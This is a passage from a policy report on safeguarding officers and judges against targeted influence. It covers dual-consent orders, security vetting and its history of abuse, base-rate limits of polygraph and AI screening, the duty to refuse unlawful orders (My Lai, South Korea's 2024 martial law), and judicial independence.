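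The colonel's case is less clear. If the order is to clear peaceful demonstrators from the square, a wrongful refusal probably causes only some delay, so a second officer's veto is a good safeguard. But if armed men are storming parliament and the order is to defend it, the attackers would need to sway only one of the two officers to keep the troops away. A government could require the second consent only for particular acts, such as using force against a crowd. Or it could let any two of three officers decide, which brings the risks of wrongful action and wrongful obstruction to 2.8% each.

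All of these arrangements depend on the officers checking the order separately. If the colonel forwards the forged legal opinion to the second officer, both may believe it, and deceiving two people is then little harder than deceiving one. The second officer should consult the service's lawyers himself. He should also be outside the colonel's chain of command, since a subordinate has even more reason to defer than a judge who is outnumbered on a panel.

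## Security vetting, continuous checks and intelligence warnings

A second officer offers little protection if a sender has compromised him too. Governments therefore use security vetting to examine many of the people they trust with secrets or sensitive posts. Gift rules and lobbying registers deal with approaches already made, while vetting tries to identify people whom a sender could easily sway and keep them out of posts where that would be dangerous.

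### What vetting tries to measure

Investigators look for signs of susceptibility, such as debts that would make money tempting, secrets that a blackmailer could use, or ties to another country that might divide a person's loyalty. They rely on these signs because they cannot know in advance how someone would respond to a bribe.

The director of national intelligence, who heads vetting policy as Security Executive Agent, sets out the American criteria in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The 13 guidelines fall roughly into four groups.

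| Weakness | Guidelines that bear on it most |
|---|---|
| Inducement | Financial considerations |
| Pressure | Foreign influence, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, criminal conduct |
| Divided loyalty | Allegiance to the United States, foreign preference, outside activities |
| Poor judgement or carelessness | Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, handling of protected information, use of information technology |

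The adjudicator, the official who decides, must weigh the whole person. A problem counts for less if it is old, if the person reported it voluntarily, or if it is unlikely to recur. A large debt that the colonel has declared and is paying off may therefore harm him less than a small one he hid. But unlike in a criminal trial, any remaining doubt counts against him.

The guidelines state that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators can only look for signs of disloyalty, such as support for sabotage or for the violent overthrow of the government.

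The guideline on foreign influence covers contact with foreigners "regardless of method" if it creates a heightened risk of manipulation or pressure. In principle that includes an AI persona run from abroad, like the one that befriended the colonel. But the persona claims to live in another city in the colonel's country, so he does not know he has a foreign contact to report.

### From periodic reviews to continuous vetting

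Anyone applying for an American security clearance needs a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them, according to RAND. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators then check records and, for the most sensitive posts, interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says investigations for high-risk posts, including those with Top Secret clearances, take an average of 82 days, against a target of 45. The council is a group of senior officials who run the vetting reforms and answer to the president. About 80% of new workers start before the full process ends, on the basis of a quicker preliminary check.

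Agencies used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years. Between investigations, they relied largely on what employees and their colleagues chose to report. Continuous vetting replaces these periodic reviews with ongoing automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, and alerts security staff to anything new. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most of the government's background investigations, stopped offering periodic reviews at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

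Continuous vetting covers everyone in national security posts, about four million people by December 2024 according to Defense One (2025). It covers 78% of all vetted workers, but only 54% of those in posts where misconduct would damage public trust without threatening national security. The council aims to cover everyone by September 2028. It rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting are late.

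Some alerts also require human investigation. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the backlog of these alerts tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people who triggered alerts, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against Soviet intelligence, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. The Soviet Union executed several of the sources he betrayed. He began spying because a divorce had left him in debt, the kind of weakness that vetting is meant to detect.

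Ames did not hide his new wealth well. He took home about $336,000 in salary over those years and spent almost $1.4 million. In 1989 he paid cash for a $540,000 house, and a colleague who knew that his wife's family was not rich reported him. An investigator found three large cash transactions, then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When the CIA reinvestigated Ames in 1991, one co-worker said in an interview that he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The polygraph examiners never saw the interviews, and Ames passed on his second attempt. The CIA did not ask banks and credit card companies for his records until 1992.

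The CIA had most of the evidence it needed, but it was spread among different people. Continuous vetting should help by bringing financial and criminal records together. It would not have caught everything, since Ames kept many deposits below $10,000 so that his banks would not report them. The tripled backlog also suggests that an alert today could stall much as the colleague's tip did.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that he had never taken a polygraph test or filed a financial disclosure form. The FBI reinvestigated him once in 25 years, and the main investigators did not see his credit reports or personnel file, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003).

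Better background checks on Hanssen might still have found little. He had no drinking, drug or gambling problem and did not spend lavishly. He went to Mass every day and expressed strongly anti-communist views. The clearest signs were at work, where he repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The computer system could have recorded these searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation. Meanwhile, the FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, whom the CIA put on leave for more than a year.

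Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. Investigators had found negative information about him before he got his Top Secret clearance, but his unit never received it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that people in the unit knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. In one, a colleague saw him copying from intelligence reports onto a sticky note. Three people deliberately failed to report all they knew, and the investigation found that members of the unit had feared security officials might "overreact".

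Checks of outside records would not have revealed what Teixeira's supervisors were saying to one another. His case also suggests that harsh responses to minor concerns can lead colleagues to report less.

All three men gave away secrets, which tends to leave traces such as copied files or unexplained cash. An officer persuaded to clear a square may leave neither. Vetting has never been tested against that kind of influence, so even a good record of catching spies would be weak evidence that it protects officials' decisions.

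### The base-rate problem

Any test for disloyalty faces a further difficulty because disloyal people are rare. The best-known illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying.

The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than could be expected from the research. An agency can set the threshold so the test fails many people or only a few.

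| | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious setting | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Lenient setting | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The suspicious setting fails only 16% of innocent people, which may sound tolerable. But there are 999 innocent people for every spy, so their errors swamp the spies. In general, the share of flagged people who are really spies is:

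b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the proportion of spies among everyone tested (the base rate), s is the proportion of spies the test catches, and f is the proportion of innocent people it flags. With b at 0.001, s at 0.8 and f at 0.16, the result is 0.5%.

Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

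A weak test can still deter people who believe in it. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. But he passed that test, which made him more confident, and passing again in 1991 made investigators less suspicious of him. In its 2003 report, the council warned that too much faith in the polygraph can lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

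### What AI monitoring would have to achieve

Suppose an agency replaced the polygraph with an AI system that monitors employees' records and computer use. The agency wants to catch eight of the ten spies, and it wants at least half the people the system flags to be guilty. The system could then wrongly flag at most eight of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 0.08%. The polygraph's false alarm rate on its suspicious setting is 200 times higher.

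Even this system would not be good enough if spies were rarer. About 3.8 million people are in continuous vetting, according to ExecutiveGov. If one in 100,000 were a spy, it would catch about 30 of the 38 spies and flag about 3,000 innocent people.

Constant monitoring also gives a system more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged an innocent employee on one day in 10,000, and its errors on different days were unrelated, it would flag 3.6% of innocent staff in a year.

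Combining several kinds of evidence works better. Suppose an agency ran three tests, each as accurate as the polygraph on its suspicious setting, and investigated only people who failed all three. It would expect to catch about five of the ten spies and flag 41 innocent people. The polygraph on its lenient setting flags almost as many innocent people but catches only two spies.

Combining screening tests works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes, the same condition that makes a panel of judges safer than a single judge. An anxious employee might fail many tests that measure stress. Bank records, travel records and computer logs mislead for different reasons, and an AI system could compare them across millions of people, which no team of investigators could do. In 2003 the council found no serious research on combining screening methods, and it expected computer scoring of polygraph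 charts to bring modest gains at best.

Published figures on continuous vetting do not show that it has solved the problem. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job site for people with clearances, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, which would be about 43,000 alerts a quarter in total. Many probably concern arrests or unpaid debts, which records can establish fairly reliably, but few can concern spies. The government's quarterly metrics count alerts but not the compromised people the system missed, a number nobody can know directly.

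An agency could estimate that number by having volunteers behave for a few months as if a foreign service had recruited them, then counting how many the system detected and how many of their innocent colleagues it flagged. To test for the kind of influence that concerns the colonel, some volunteers should show no sign except a new online friend. The system would probably miss most of these volunteers unless it read private messages, which would be a serious intrusion on millions of people.

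### Officials whom nobody vets

The American guidelines do not apply to the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or other federal judges appointed by the president, but their staff need clearances to see classified material. The FBI checks the backgrounds of federal judicial nominees but does not keep checking them once they are on the bench. Britain does not vet members of Parliament.

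The main reason is the separation of powers. Executive agencies do the vetting, so a power to reject legislators and judges would let the government choose the people meant to check it. If the interior ministry could withdraw the undecided senator's clearance, it could keep her from seeing the intelligence said to justify the state of emergency. Another reason is that voters may want a representative with large debts or close relatives abroad. In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the House could not exclude an elected member who met the qualifications in the Constitution.

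Some countries have vetted judges anyway, usually because corruption was so widespread that leaving them alone seemed worse. Albania began re-examining all its judges and prosecutors after a constitutional reform in 2016, checking their assets, links to organised crime and competence. International observers monitored the process, partly to keep the government from abusing it. Vetting can remove corrupt judges, but the court may be unable to rule against anyone while it lasts. More than half of those examined in Albania lost their posts or resigned, and for well over a year the Constitutional Court had too few judges to rule on cases.

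### Warnings from intelligence services

Governments can warn officials they cannot vet. In January 2022 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, sent an alert to all members of Parliament about Christine Lee, a London lawyer. MI5 said she was knowingly interfering in politics in coordination with the United Front Work Department, a Chinese Communist Party body that builds influence abroad. It also accused her of arranging covert donations to parties and legislators on behalf of foreign nationals. Lee challenged the alert before a tribunal and lost in 2024.

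In November 2025 MI5 issued an alert about two LinkedIn profiles in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. The speaker of the House of Commons told members that Chinese nationals were using such profiles "to conduct outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security. *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (Hui, 2025) reports that the aim was to collect information and lay the groundwork for long-term relationships. The targets included parliamentary staff, economists and think tank consultants as well as lawmakers. China's embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication".

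The intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, followed in June 2026 with a joint notice that they called unprecedented, according to Bloomberg's *US, 'Five Eyes' Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). They warned that Chinese military intelligence was using networking sites and online job platforms to target government and military personnel and anyone else with access to classified or privileged information.

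An alert that names a person can have an immediate effect. Lee's son, whom MI5 did not accuse of anything, resigned from his job with a member of Parliament on the day of the 2022 alert. Lee had a real identity and a career in London, so she could not easily start again under another name. But whoever ran the two LinkedIn profiles could replace them in an afternoon, and could use AI to create hundreds more. Warnings about such profiles therefore have to describe methods, which are harder to act on than a name.

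There is little public evidence on whether general warnings change what officials do. The closest good evidence is about phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to click on harmful links. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system for eight months. Trained employees fell for simulated attacks less often than the others, but by less than two percentage points. Legislators may pay more attention to a letter from MI5 than hospital staff do to routine training. MI5 could test this by sending harmless simulated approaches, before and after an alert, to legislators who had agreed to take part.

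A private warning to a particular target is probably more useful. For example, the members of Congress whose names appeared in the GoLaxy files would want to know which of their online contacts to doubt.

The United States has closed or cut several of the units that did this work. In February 2025 Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, which had briefed officials on threats against them. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated intelligence on foreign influence operations. The administration argued that these units duplicated other work or had helped to suppress Americans' speech.

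Before the 2026 midterm elections, sources described weakening cooperation on foreign influence between the federal government and its state and industry partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). But the FBI joined the Five Eyes notice, so American warnings about recruitment by spies have not stopped. The cuts fell mainly on units that dealt with influence, where the sender may want a vote or a change of opinion rather than secrets.

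### When vetting becomes a test of loyalty to a leader

The main objection to vetting is that whoever controls it can use it to remove people who disagree with the government. American history gives this objection a good deal of support.

The current guidelines still cite President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 order, since amended by later presidents, as part of their legal basis. The original order listed "sexual perversion" as a security concern, and agencies used it to dismiss thousands of gay employees, arguing that gay people were open to blackmail. But the threat of dismissal gave blackmailers much of their leverage, so the policy made gay employees easier to blackmail. The guidelines now forbid discrimination based on sexual orientation.

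In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. A review board had found him loyal but recommended against clearing him, partly because of his conduct in opposing the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists could see that unwelcome advice might end their careers. The government annulled the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death.

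Recent cases involve the president more directly. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter during the 2020 election campaign. The letter suggested that Russia might be behind the release of emails said to belong to Joe Biden's son. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. Four federal judges struck down such orders in 2025, and the government appealed. *The New York Times* reported in July 2025 that the FBI had used polygraph tests to ask senior employees whether they had criticised its director, Kash Patel.

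In defence of these actions, former officials have no right to see secrets, and Trump accused the letter's signatories in his order of using the prestige of their old posts to influence an election. But the guidelines are for judging whether a person is a security risk, and signing a public letter is little evidence either way.

Employees have limited protection if an agency abuses its power. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. The guidelines allow an appeal within the executive branch but create no right to go to court. Because any doubt counts against the employee, an agency can also easily disguise a political decision.

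AI makes it easier to misuse security vetting to find critics. Agencies may already check employees' public social media posts, under a directive listed in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent*. A system that is poor at finding spies could still be very good at finding critics, because critics are far more common and often state their views publicly. An official who wanted a list of officers likely to refuse an order could have a language model compile one from millions of posts.

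Vetting used in this way would produce the capture it is meant to prevent, because the officers who kept their clearances would be the ones most willing to obey. There might be no bribe or threat for anyone to discover.

Legislators could make such abuse harder by limiting the criteria to conduct and forbidding agencies to count lawful criticism of a leader as disloyalty. They could also let an independent panel, whose members all have clearances, review any decision to remove a senior officer's access. The agency would still need to be able to suspend access at once, since a real spy could do great damage while the panel deliberated. Because of that exception, the defence ministry could still suspend the colonel the night before the order, put a more compliant officer in command, and have the square cleared before the panel met.

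## The duty to refuse unlawful orders, and military neutrality

If the colonel keeps his command, he must decide for himself whether to clear the square. The law limits his freedom to refuse. Soldiers must normally presume that an order is lawful, and they have a duty to refuse only a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable soldier would recognize as illegal. Many unlawful orders are less obvious, and a skilled sender of targeted messages has the most to gain from those.

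### The American, German and Israeli rules

Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command. Article 92 covers other lawful orders and regulations. Neither article punishes disobedience of an unlawful order. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys risks punishment if the order is found to be lawful. The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime.

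Soldiers who obey an unlawful order can plead that they were following orders. The defence fails if they knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

| | If the officer obeys | If the officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful order | No offence | A court-martial can convict him |
| Unlawful order, but not plainly so | He has a defence, unless he knew it was unlawful | No offence, provided the court agrees that it was unlawful |
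| Manifestly unlawful order | He has no defence | He has done his duty |

Service members who refuse an order they believe is illegal can be punished if a military judge finds it lawful. In 1995 Michael New, an American army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission because he believed the order was illegal. A military judge ruled the order lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

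The Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders" to violate the law of war. One of its examples is an order to fire on the shipwrecked, according to POGO's *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*. In September 2025, American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that they accused of smuggling drugs. Press reports said that one attack included a second strike to kill survivors clinging to the wreckage. The administration defended both the campaign and the second strike as lawful. An officer asked to join the campaign would have faced a legal question that experts disputed, but an order to kill the survivors would have been very close to the manual's example.

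Germany's Soldiers Act is stricter on paper. A soldier must not follow any order that would involve committing a crime, even if the crime is not obvious. But if he does follow it, he is guilty only if he recognised the crime or it was obvious from what he knew. He may also ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. The colonel could refuse on this last ground if the interior minister wanted the square cleared for a private party.

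The best-known statement of the test comes from Israel. On October 29, 1956, the army moved a curfew on Arab villages to an earlier hour while many residents were still at work. Border police in Kafr Qasim, who had orders to shoot anyone found outside, killed about 50 returning villagers. Officers in neighbouring villages mostly let latecomers through. In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the men, all of whom were free by 1960. The court held that the illegality of a manifestly unlawful order flies over it "like a black flag", unlike illegality that only a legal expert could detect.

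### Conscience, resistance and neutrality

A conscientious objector refuses to serve because of his moral or religious beliefs, even if his orders are lawful. American law recognises only objectors who oppose all war. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by men who objected only to the war in Vietnam. German courts have gone further. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court relied on freedom of conscience to clear Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq.

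The duty to refuse unlawful orders is much narrower than political resistance, which aims to change a policy or bring down a government. The duty depends on the law rather than on the officer's beliefs, and an officer fulfills it by declining to carry out the act. If a minister gave a colonel a manifestly unlawful order to fire on demonstrators, the colonel would have to keep his troops from firing, but he would not be entitled to arrest the minister.

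Military neutrality means that the armed forces serve whichever government lawfully holds office and do not use their power to favour a party or faction. Neutrality can discourage an officer from refusing an order, because questioning an elected president may feel like a political act. It can also support refusal, because soldiers who stop an opposition party from voting have taken a side. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, apologised in 2020 for walking with President Trump across a square near the White House that police had just cleared of protesters. He said his presence had created a perception that the military was involved in domestic politics.

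The colonel could test his own neutrality by imagining the parties had changed places. If he would clear a crowd of the government's opponents but not an identical crowd of its supporters, he is favouring the government. This test can reveal bias but not whether the order is lawful, since a government might treat both crowds illegally.

### My Lai

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers in My Lai, in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot people they had rounded up, and he joined in the shooting. Most of the men given such orders obeyed. A few refused, including the machine gunner Robert Maples, who would not fire into a ditch full of villagers.

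Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing from the air, landed between the American soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. Thompson was outside Calley's chain of command. He had also not attended the briefing at which Calley's company was told that the civilians would have left for market and that anyone still in the village would be an enemy.

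Calley was the only soldier convicted for the killings, and he spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest. On appeal, his lawyers argued that a soldier should lose the defence of superior orders only if the order's illegality would have been obvious to someone of the "commonest understanding". The military's highest court upheld the conviction in 1973 because even such a person would have known that killing unarmed captives was illegal. Most of the men at My Lai obeyed the order even though it was obviously illegal under the strictest version of the test.

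### South Korea on December 3, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a majority vote. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes two colonels who slowed the operation. Military helicopters needed approval from one of them, Kim Moon-sang, to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 22:46, because the callers would not give a clear purpose for the flights. The helicopters did not reach the Assembly until 23:40. The other colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to stop before Seogang Bridge and wait. At about 01:00, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

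Other officers passed the orders down. Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon told him over a secure phone to break down the door if necessary and drag the lawmakers out (The Asia Business Daily, *Kwak Jonggeun Testifies in Yoon's Insurrection Trial*). The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Remains Silent at Last Trial Before Presidential Election* (2025) reports that prosecutors played a recording of a brigadier general telling a battalion commander to climb the wall and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon disputed the testimony about his orders.

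Cho testified that he received his order from Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, The Asia Business Daily reported. Lee told the Constitutional Court that he had considered the instruction to go to parliament an order and still believed martial law was legitimate, according to NBC News' *South Korean military officer says he believed Yoon's martial law was 'legitimate'*. An officer who overheard Yoon's calls to Lee also believed at first that the president was acting within the law, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. Cho recognised his order as wrong that night, but not everyone around him did. One reason may be that the constitution lets a president declare martial law, although it does not let him stop the legislature from ending it.

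In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had meant to paralyse the National Assembly (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). The former defence minister received 30 years. The court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because prosecutors had not proved that they knew of and shared the aim of subverting the constitution, according to Just Security. The ruling is fair to the two men, but it also makes it legally safer for subordinates to take part in an operation when their leader hides its purpose.

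Kim's refusal is especially instructive because he only had to decide whether the callers had answered a routine question, not whether martial law was constitutional. The delay from the refusals gave lawmakers more time to reach the chamber. The operation also failed because crowds gathered outside and parliamentary staff barricaded the doors.

### What American troops say they would refuse

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American service members and published its first results in August 2025. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80% understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. The lab also asked them to describe in their own words when they would disobey a superior's order. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) reports that just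 over 40% gave specific examples. Harming civilians was mentioned by 26%, and another 15% mentioned other violations, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops.

Because the question was open-ended, a soldier who did not mention a particular unlawful order might still refuse it. But most respondents gave no concrete example, and the most common answer describes the kind of violence that the black flag test already covers, whereas an order to seal off a parliament need not injure anyone. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, says that whether troops would actually disobey is a "murkier question" (UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*), and My Lai is a reason to share her caution.

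### The 2025 video and Senator Kelly

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, released a video addressed to American troops. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told them, "You can refuse illegal orders." The lawmakers also said that troops "must" refuse such orders. Under American military law, soldiers may refuse any unlawful order at their own risk, but they are required to refuse only manifestly unlawful ones. The lawmakers did not explain the difference, and critics complained that they named no particular order.

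President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the six. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already censured Kelly and begun a process that could reduce his retirement rank and pension. In his letter, Hegseth accused Kelly of describing lawful operations as illegal and advising troops to refuse orders related to them.

Kelly sued, and on February 12, 2026, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the punishment in *Kelly v. Hegseth*. Leon accepted that serving troops have weaker free speech rights because the military needs obedience. But no court had applied that principle to retired service members, let alone to a senator who helps oversee the military. He found that Kelly was likely to win on free speech grounds and did not decide his other claims.

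The government appealed. In April the other five lawmakers told the appeals court that they too had faced retribution for reminding troops of their duty (Members of Congress, *Kelly v Hegseth Goodlander et al amicus brief*, 2026). At the hearing on May 7, the government's lawyer argued that retired officers who want to be free of the military's obligations must give up its benefits (Bloomberg Government, *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*). The judges disagreed about whether Kelly had urged troops to disobey lawful orders and appeared likely to split (Law360, *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al*, 2026). The court had not ruled by June.

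The video openly tried to influence soldiers. Its makers gave their names, addressed every soldier at once, and left the government free to answer. A secret message to one colonel has none of these protections. Leon's ruling would do little to protect the colonel if he were an American officer, because he is still serving. If the government can punish retired officers for publicly explaining the duty to refuse unlawful orders, he may have fewer people to learn it from.

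### A persuasive legal memo

Suppose the colonel receives a 12-page memo the evening before the operation. It argues that the demonstration is an unlawful blockade, that the emergency law allows the army to remove it, and that courts have upheld similar orders. A real lawyer at the interior ministry has signed it, but an AI system wrote it after studying the colonel's record. The memo dwells on a riot early in his career, when his unit arrived too late to stop a killing.

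The memo only has to make the order look arguably lawful, which moves it from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. The colonel then no longer has a clear duty to refuse. If he obeys, he can cite the memo in his defence, but if he refuses, he risks his career on his own judgment that the memo is wrong.

Legal advice has protected people in this way before. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department told the CIA that it could lawfully use waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, on a prisoner. The department later withdrew much of their reasoning. But in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on the department's advice in good faith. A 2005 law had already made such reliance an important factor in deciding whether a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that a practice was unlawful.

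Senior lawyers wrote those memos to cover a whole programme. AI makes it easy to write a different memo for every officer in a chain of command, addressing that officer's particular doubts. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A colonel with one night to check 40 citations in such a memo might well miss a false one.

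The black flag test still protects against the worst orders, because no memo could make shooting unarmed captives seem arguably lawful. It protects least when an order is illegal because of its purpose or constitutional setting, such as an order to peacefully close a road that legislators need to reach parliament. An ordinary officer may not see that such an order is illegal, and an argument tailored to him can keep him from seeing it.

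The presumption that orders are lawful stops outsiders from paralysing an army by raising doubts, which is a strong reason to keep it. If officers instead had to refuse any order they seriously doubted, a sender could exploit that rule too. If armed men were storming parliament, for example, their allies could send the colonel an equally polished memo arguing that he had no authority to defend it.

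### Messages from fellow officers

A sender may be able to get the colonel to obey an order he still believes is unlawful. Suppose that four other commanders share his belief, but each of the five will refuse only if he expects at least two of the others to refuse. All five will refuse if they expect one another to, but if private messages convince each of them that the other four have agreed to obey, all five will obey.

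Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s suggest how strong this pressure can be. A scientist instructed volunteers to give another person what appeared to be electric shocks. In the standard version, about 65% continued to the highest voltage. Only 10% did so when two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on. When an actor gave the shocks and the volunteer had only a minor task, more than 90% continued. Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, and a laboratory is very different from an army. Still, the experiments suggest that falsely telling someone that colleagues agree could be as useful to a sender as a good legal argument.

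The colonel can protect himself by calling the other commanders directly. Many armies would be suspicious of that call, since officers who discuss refusing orders can look like they are planning a coup. A military service could reduce the danger by letting commanders compare their orders with a military lawyer on the line.

### Legal advisers, written orders and training

An independent legal adviser is the most direct safeguard against a persuasive memo, because he can tell the colonel what it left out. American law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent advice military lawyers give commanders, but it does not prevent the government from replacing those lawyers. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force, saying he did not want roadblocks to the president's orders. Fixed terms would make such lawyers more independent, and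 the colonel should also be able to consult a lawyer outside his chain of command.

South Korea offers some evidence that consultation helps. Colonel Yang Seung-cheol of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, who was assigned to deploy to an election commission office, testified that he and eight staff members had assessed the order together, according to Financial News. Legal officers at the command had objected to seizing the commission's servers, and the command's teams never went in.

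Written orders also make it harder for a superior to deny what he said. Yoon's commanders gave conflicting accounts in court. Lim (2025) reports in *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses in the trial* that Kwak said he had heard an order to arrest lawmakers, Lee denied it, and the head of counterintelligence stayed silent. A written order that stated its purpose would have settled much of this, and some superiors might have refused to sign one. Requiring written orders would be too slow for combat, but a government could do so whenever soldiers may use force against civilians at home. A written order can still be unlawful, and its official appearance may make it more persuasive.

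Training could give officers more practice with difficult cases. Troops "are not trained in legal nuances, and they are conditioned to obey", Carpenter and a colleague wrote in Minnesota Lawyer (2025). The troops in their survey most often mentioned harm to civilians, so exercises should include unlawful orders that involve no bloodshed, such as seizing ballot boxes. They should also include lawful orders accompanied by persuasive arguments for refusing. Without these, an army might train its officers to refuse too readily and mistake this for success.

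Lawmakers can also leave fewer orders in doubt by deciding some cases in advance. In July 2025 South Korea's legislature barred soldiers and police from entering the National Assembly under martial law without its speaker's permission. An officer ordered to enter under martial law now needs to ask only whether the speaker has agreed, however persuasive the memo that comes with the order. A similar rule would protect the parliament in the colonel's country, but it would not settle whether he may clear the square outside.

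## Independence of courts and anti-corruption agencies from governments

Rules on gifts, private messages and vetting protect individual officials, but they may do little if one political faction decides who becomes a judge, who gets punished and how long officials stay in office. A parliament can forbid soldiers to enter its chamber, as South Korea's has, but a court must be willing to enforce the ban.

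### Law and practice

A judge is independent as a person if she can decide a case without improper pressure from anyone, including senior judges. A court is independent as an institution if the government cannot control its appointments, discipline, budget or judges' tenure. Either kind of independence can exist in law, if statutes guarantee it, or in practice, if those in power respect it even when they dislike the result.

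The judge in the television licence case could obey every rule on gifts and ex parte communications and still be under pressure. If the justice minister can transfer her to a distant town or have her disciplined for a ruling, he may get the licence revoked without contacting her.

Judicial independence can weaken in practice even as the law strengthens it. In 2023 Hungary gave its National Judicial Council, where judges elect 14 of the 15 members, a binding say over many decisions about how the courts are run. But the European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Hungary* (2026) describes smear campaigns in late 2025 that used leaked personal data against several judges. The presidents of their courts opened internal investigations into the judges' integrity rather than condemning the attacks. The share of Hungarians who rated judicial independence as good fell from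 38% in 2025 to 31% in 2026.

In Poland the same measure rose from 24% to 42% in a year, according to the European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Poland* (2026). The main law that gave politicians control over judicial appointments was still in force, but a new government had stopped punishing judges for their rulings. These are opinion surveys, and some people may trust the courts more under a government they like.

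### How Hungary's government took control

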